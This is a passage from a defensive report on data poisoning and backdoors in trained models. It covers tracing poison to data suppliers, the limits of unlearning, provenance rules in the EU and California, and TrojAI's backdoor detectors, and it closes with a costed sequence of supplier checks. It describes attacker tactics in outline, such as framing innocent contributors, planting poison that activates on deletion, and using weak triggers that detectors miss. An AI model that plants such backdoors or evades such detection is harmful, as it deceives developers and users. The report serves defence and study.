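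An investigation can end early if the company has deleted training data. *Poison Forensics* needs the full training set, and investigators cannot calculate a gradient for a photograph that was erased to save space or protect privacy. A dataset of web addresses can cause the same problem if the pictures have changed since training. If the company kept the digests, it can at least check whether a copy from the supplier matches the original.

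An attacker can also try to frame an innocent contributor. Shan and colleagues warn that someone could design an input that makes the model give a wrong answer, which the tracing tool would then attribute to the wrong contributor. Gao and colleagues add that users could send false reports. Both groups recommend that a person review the result. Shan and colleagues also tested their tool on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, and it never misclassified these as poisoning, but the test didn't include deliberate attempts to frame anyone.

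Even a correct trace doesn't show that the contributor meant harm. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% whose effect on the model most resembled that of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%. Yet the removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, whose contributors had almost certainly not meant to weaken safety training. To show intent, the company would need other evidence, such as messages, payments or repeated poisoning after a warning.

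### Repairing the model

The most dependable repair is to retrain the model without the bad data. When Gao and colleagues removed the files that CodeTracer found, the attacks' success rates fell from 17–89% to 3% or less.

This works only if the company removes nearly all of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which an attacker altered 1% of the training data. Even when the researchers knew 80% of the altered examples and retrained without them, the damage remained. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the unidentified poison puts the backdoor back into the new model. Removing all of supplier 7's photographs avoids this problem, because the company doesn't need to know which ones are poisoned. But the company also loses the supplier's good photographs, and any poison that arrived under another name stays in.

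Retraining a large model may cost too much. If the company kept a copy of the model from before it added supplier 7's data, it can save money by restarting from that copy. If it built the model from separate modules or trained one classifier per supplier, it can drop the affected part.

Otherwise, it can try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training time. None did as well as retraining across the different attacks. The table shows some of their results on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, for poison meant to lower overall accuracy.

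| Repair | Accuracy, 750 poisoned pictures | Accuracy, 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on clean data only | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a teacher–student method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps on the poison | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Further training on clean data came close to full retraining here, but it typically failed to remove targeted poison, though accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high. Results also varied by task, and a method that worked on the image classifier could fail on GPT-2.

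Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why the poison's effects are hard to undo, and they tested both on simpler models. Poison moves the weights further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more training than the limit allows. It also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back.

Unlearning sometimes succeeds against simple backdoors. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one even though the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. This method weakens the weights most closely tied to the bad data. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. But the original method, one of eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, didn't remove their harder poisons. *MUBox*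 (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, likewise found that success depended heavily on the type of attack.

Deleting data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* (2022) describes an attacker who sends poison with other examples that cancel its effect, then asks the company to delete those other examples. The company can reduce this risk by removing everything from the same source at once. After any repair, it should test the model on the photograph from the junction, other stop signs with yellow stickers, and ordinary signs.

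## How are these checks used in working pipelines, and what do rules require?

Few commercial developers publish how they check their data suppliers. The fullest accounts come from teams that released their data or described it in a research paper. These teams mostly use source information to settle licensing questions and improve data quality, and they write little about deliberate poisoning.

### Open text corpora

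Dolma is a corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI released for language-model research. In *Dolma* (2024), Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe building it from Common Crawl pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Each document has an identifier and the name of its source, and may also have the dates it was written and collected. Before training, software filters the documents by language and quality and removes duplicates, toxic text and some personal information. The researchers chose between filters by training small models on the filtered data and comparing their benchmark scores.

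All Common Crawl pages come under one broad source, so testing individual sites requires grouping the pages by web address. The filters also target bad writing rather than poison. When Graf and colleagues ran poisoned comments through similar filters, the poisoned comments passed almost as often as ordinary ones.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a later corpus of openly licensed text whose sources were checked more closely. The researchers were worried about "license laundering", in which somebody posts another person's work under an open licence without permission, so they examined by hand the 1,000 openly licensed web domains that supplied the most text and kept only 537. They also trained separate small models on the larger sources and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. Comparing models this way, like other accuracy tests,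 could still miss a backdoor.

### Paid and volunteer annotators

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI screened applicants by comparing their judgements with its researchers' own. The contractors later agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, though, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it couldn't check those labels against a second opinion. Outsiders can't look for suspicious patterns either, because OpenAI hasn't released data showing which contractor labelled which comparison.

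*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from over 13,500 volunteers. Other volunteers reviewed each message before it entered the dataset, and could mark it as spam. The published record for each message gives an anonymous author number, the date, the language and the outcome of the review. A company could therefore remove everything that one volunteer wrote and retrain without it. It couldn't remove a dishonest reviewer's ratings, because the release combines the ratings for each message without identifying the reviewers.

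### Shared malware feeds

Antivirus companies train their detectors partly on files from shared services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and see which of dozens of antivirus products flag it. For each upload, VirusTotal records the time, the country and an anonymous code for the uploader, all of which paying customers can see.

That information can be lost when the feed is turned into a training set. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs that lists each file's hash and the month it first appeared, but not who uploaded it. A file is labeled malicious if roughly 40 or more antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. But the products' verdicts aren't independent. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky deliberately marked ten harmless files as malicious and uploaded them. According to Reuters, as many as 14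 other companies were flagging them within a week and a half.

There have also been real attempts to corrupt these feeds. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes one from 2020 in its ATLAS database of attacks on AI. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one program into many variants and uploaded them within a short time. Some of the variants couldn't run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family. The files all had the same compilation time, which helped expose them. The case study doesn't identify the uploader or show that any detector changed as a result.

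An earlier campaign did cause harm. Reuters reported in 2015 that Microsoft's antivirus software had blocked genuine printer software in 2013 because somebody had put malicious code into a copy of it and the two files looked alike. Microsoft later found thousands of good files altered in this way. Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that their company had run such a campaign against its rivals, which Kaspersky denied. Antivirus companies rarely disclose how they now decide which shared files to trust.

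### What official guidance recommends

The NSA (2025) released *AI Data Security*, which is voluntary guidance, on 22 May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, lists ten practices, most of them about records and storage. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to keep a signed, append-only database of where data came from, so a cropped photograph becomes a new entry instead of replacing the old one. Whoever changes an item should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the guidance advises the organisation to stop the run and audit the whole database.

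The guidance also tells buyers to consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that they know of nothing compromised in their data. An honest supplier who has never looked for poison can sign such a certificate, so it is more useful for settling who pays after an incident than for preventing one. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data at all if they can't check it properly.

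Two other recommendations look weak against attacks that researchers have since demonstrated. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that this does little to stop a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can even strengthen one. The agencies also treat slow changes in a model's performance as probable drift and abrupt ones as a likely attack, but a patient attacker can make slow changes too, and a backdoor may not affect ordinary performance. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of web-scale datasets, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

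NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary as well. It defines common terms for developers and describes the known defences and their limits, but doesn't specify tests that a dataset must pass.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty to deal with poisoning. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, among other things, to keep track of where their training data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. Neither article prescribes a particular test, so a provider could choose methods such as signatures or source comparisons.

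Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The road-sign company might not have to comply with either article even after 2028, because cars are among the products for which the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to the industry's own safety rules.

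Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, already have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. They must use the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a six-page form that covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Its section on processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but not poisoning.

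The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Models released before it took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched until 12 January 2026 and found five summaries. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models by then.

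### What California requires

California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites before offering a system to Californians. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, how much data they contain, when the developer collected it, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. Developers need not say whether they checked the data for poison or name individual works or contributors in the summary.

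Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague, and would force the company to reveal trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in effect.

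The table separates duties to disclose sources from duties to test them.

| Rule | Disclose sources? | Test for poisoning? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and NIST guidance | Recommends keeping records | Recommends checks | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | In technical documentation, not publicly | Suitable measures, but no set test | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
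| EU training-data summary | Publicly, in outline | No | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Publicly, in outline | No | In effect, under challenge |

Public summaries can still help a defender a little. If a website turns out to have served poisoned data, a company can use the summaries to see which outside models may have trained on it. An attacker can use the same summaries to choose targets, but the sites most likely to be listed are the largest ones, whose domain names are the least likely to expire.

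### Bills of materials and metadata standards

These laws leave companies to decide how to keep their internal records, and several standard formats exist. A bill of materials lets a company find every product affected by a faulty component. SPDX, a bill-of-materials format from the Linux Foundation, added a section for datasets in 2024. It can record who created a dataset, how they collected and processed it, which sensor they used and any known biases. CycloneDX, a similar format from the security organisation OWASP, has covered machine learning since 2023. It can link a model to its training datasets and name the people responsible for each one.

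In 2024, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard for describing datasets. It covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, with fields for place of origin, dates, collection method, licence and any consent. The alliance reported that, in a trial, IBM took 58% less time to clear outside data for use. That figure comes from the organisations promoting the standard, and it measures the speed of approval rather than the accuracy of the records.

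There is little evidence that these checks are widely used. An earlier study that Blankvoort and colleagues cite found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had even a basic description page, which takes far less work to write than a full bill of materials.

In 2023, researchers found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that, because records were missing, nobody could list all the image generators trained on it. A bill of materials would have helped identify them, but only if each developer had filled it in correctly. Cesarano and Monperrus also warn that SLSA and in-toto, two established ways of recording how software was built, can't properly represent the history of an AI model, which may have many parents in different organisations. None of these formats requires anyone to test the data.

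### Lessons from TrojAI

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began work in 2020, mostly tested finished models. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get models from outside and never see the training data. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was therefore outside the programme's original scope. Its results show how much a company can expect from a final test after training, but not how well source checks work.

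The programme settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions. Large language models have too many possible triggers for a full search to be feasible.

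A detector with a perfect record can fail on slightly different backdoors. In one round of tests on language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones without error, but the triggers in those models worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the results were little better than guessing. Less reliable triggers can still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker triggers made little difference to most detectors, so a company can't assume that a result for one kind of model applies to another.

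False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses too, so they are worth fixing, but they don't show that any supplier cheated.

Detectors also tended to overfit the models they were trained on, and combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme found no way to guarantee that a repaired model was free of its backdoor. Its report recommends using several defences together, including careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on the running model and continued monitoring.

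### An order of checks for 50 suppliers

Suppose the road-sign company now has 50 suppliers, each sending 2,000 photographs, and a trusted set of 1,000 photographs. Staff time costs $40 an hour, a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour, and a small training run takes six minutes. These invented figures illustrate how the cost and the false alarms add up. The third column assumes that all 50 suppliers are honest.

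| Check, in order | Cost | Suppliers wrongly flagged | What to do after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signatures, digests and complete records | 4 staff hours | About 14 | Hold the delivery and ask for a valid key or a fresh copy |
| 2. Shared owners, bank details or original sources | 8 staff hours | A few | Treat linked suppliers as one in later checks |
| 3. Different labels on near-identical photographs | 4 staff hours | Few | Correct the label, and review a supplier that is repeatedly wrong |
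| 4. Staff relabel 100 photographs per supplier | 15 staff hours | About 1 | Relabel 300 more |
| 5. Comparison with the trusted set | 5 staff hours, 1 processor hour | About 5 | Look at the photographs and the places they show |
| 6. Training with and without each supplier | 50 processor hours | About 1 | Repeat with a fresh selection of other suppliers |
| 7. Backdoor scan of the finished model | 24 processor hours | Unknown | Search the data for the suspected trigger and group the matches by supplier |

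The total, not counting the trusted set, is 36 staff hours and 75 processor hours, or about $1,700, most of which pays for people to look at photographs.

The estimate for the first check assumes suppliers manage their keys no better than the developers on Maven Central, where about 27% of signatures failed, nearly all because of problems with keys. The company shouldn't accuse anyone yet, but it shouldn't train on the delivery until the supplier fixes the problem. If the digest of a fresh copy still doesn't match, the company should find out who could have changed the files.

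The company next checks for linked suppliers because every later comparison assumes suppliers are independent. It then searches for conflicting labels before removing duplicates.

For the fourth check, suppose honest suppliers mislabel 2% of their photographs and the company flags anyone with at least six errors in 100. An honest supplier has about a 1.6% chance of reaching six, so 50 of them would produce an average of 0.8 false alarms. A supplier with 10% of its labels wrong would reach six about 94% of the time. With the larger sample of 300, the company could set the limit at 15 errors, which an honest supplier would almost never reach.

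However, counting errors is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose supplier 7 hides 50 stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled as speed limit signs, among its 2,000 photographs. Including its ordinary mistakes, its sample would average between four and five errors and fail less than a third of the time. But the sample has a 72% chance of including at least two of the stickered signs. The honest suppliers' samples contain only about 100 errors in total, so an employee can look through every wrong label in about an hour and would probably notice the stickers.

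The fifth check will mostly flag suppliers who work in unusual places, so the company shouldn't reject anyone on that result alone and may need to extend its trusted set.

For the sixth check, the company picks ten other suppliers at random and trains two small models, one on their data alone and one with the tested supplier's data added. It does this five times per supplier, so testing all 50 takes 500 training runs. If it flags only results more than two standard deviations worse than normal, chance alone should produce about one false alarm among the 50. A supplier that fails again with a new random selection of other suppliers deserves a full review, since an honest one would rarely fail twice by chance.

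The final scan can't establish whether a supplier poisoned the data, because TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors and an alarm may come from a natural weakness in the model rather than a planted backdoor. If the scan suggests that a yellow square is a trigger, the company can search all 100,000 photographs for yellow squares and check who sent the ones that contain them.

The company should drop a supplier's data when a person has seen the bad photographs, or when two different kinds of check point to the same supplier and the supplier can't explain why. Otherwise, it can hold the delivery or limit how many of the supplier's photographs it uses while it investigates. It should also keep a copy of every delivery, including rejected ones, with the supplier's name and the results of each check, so it can trace errors later.
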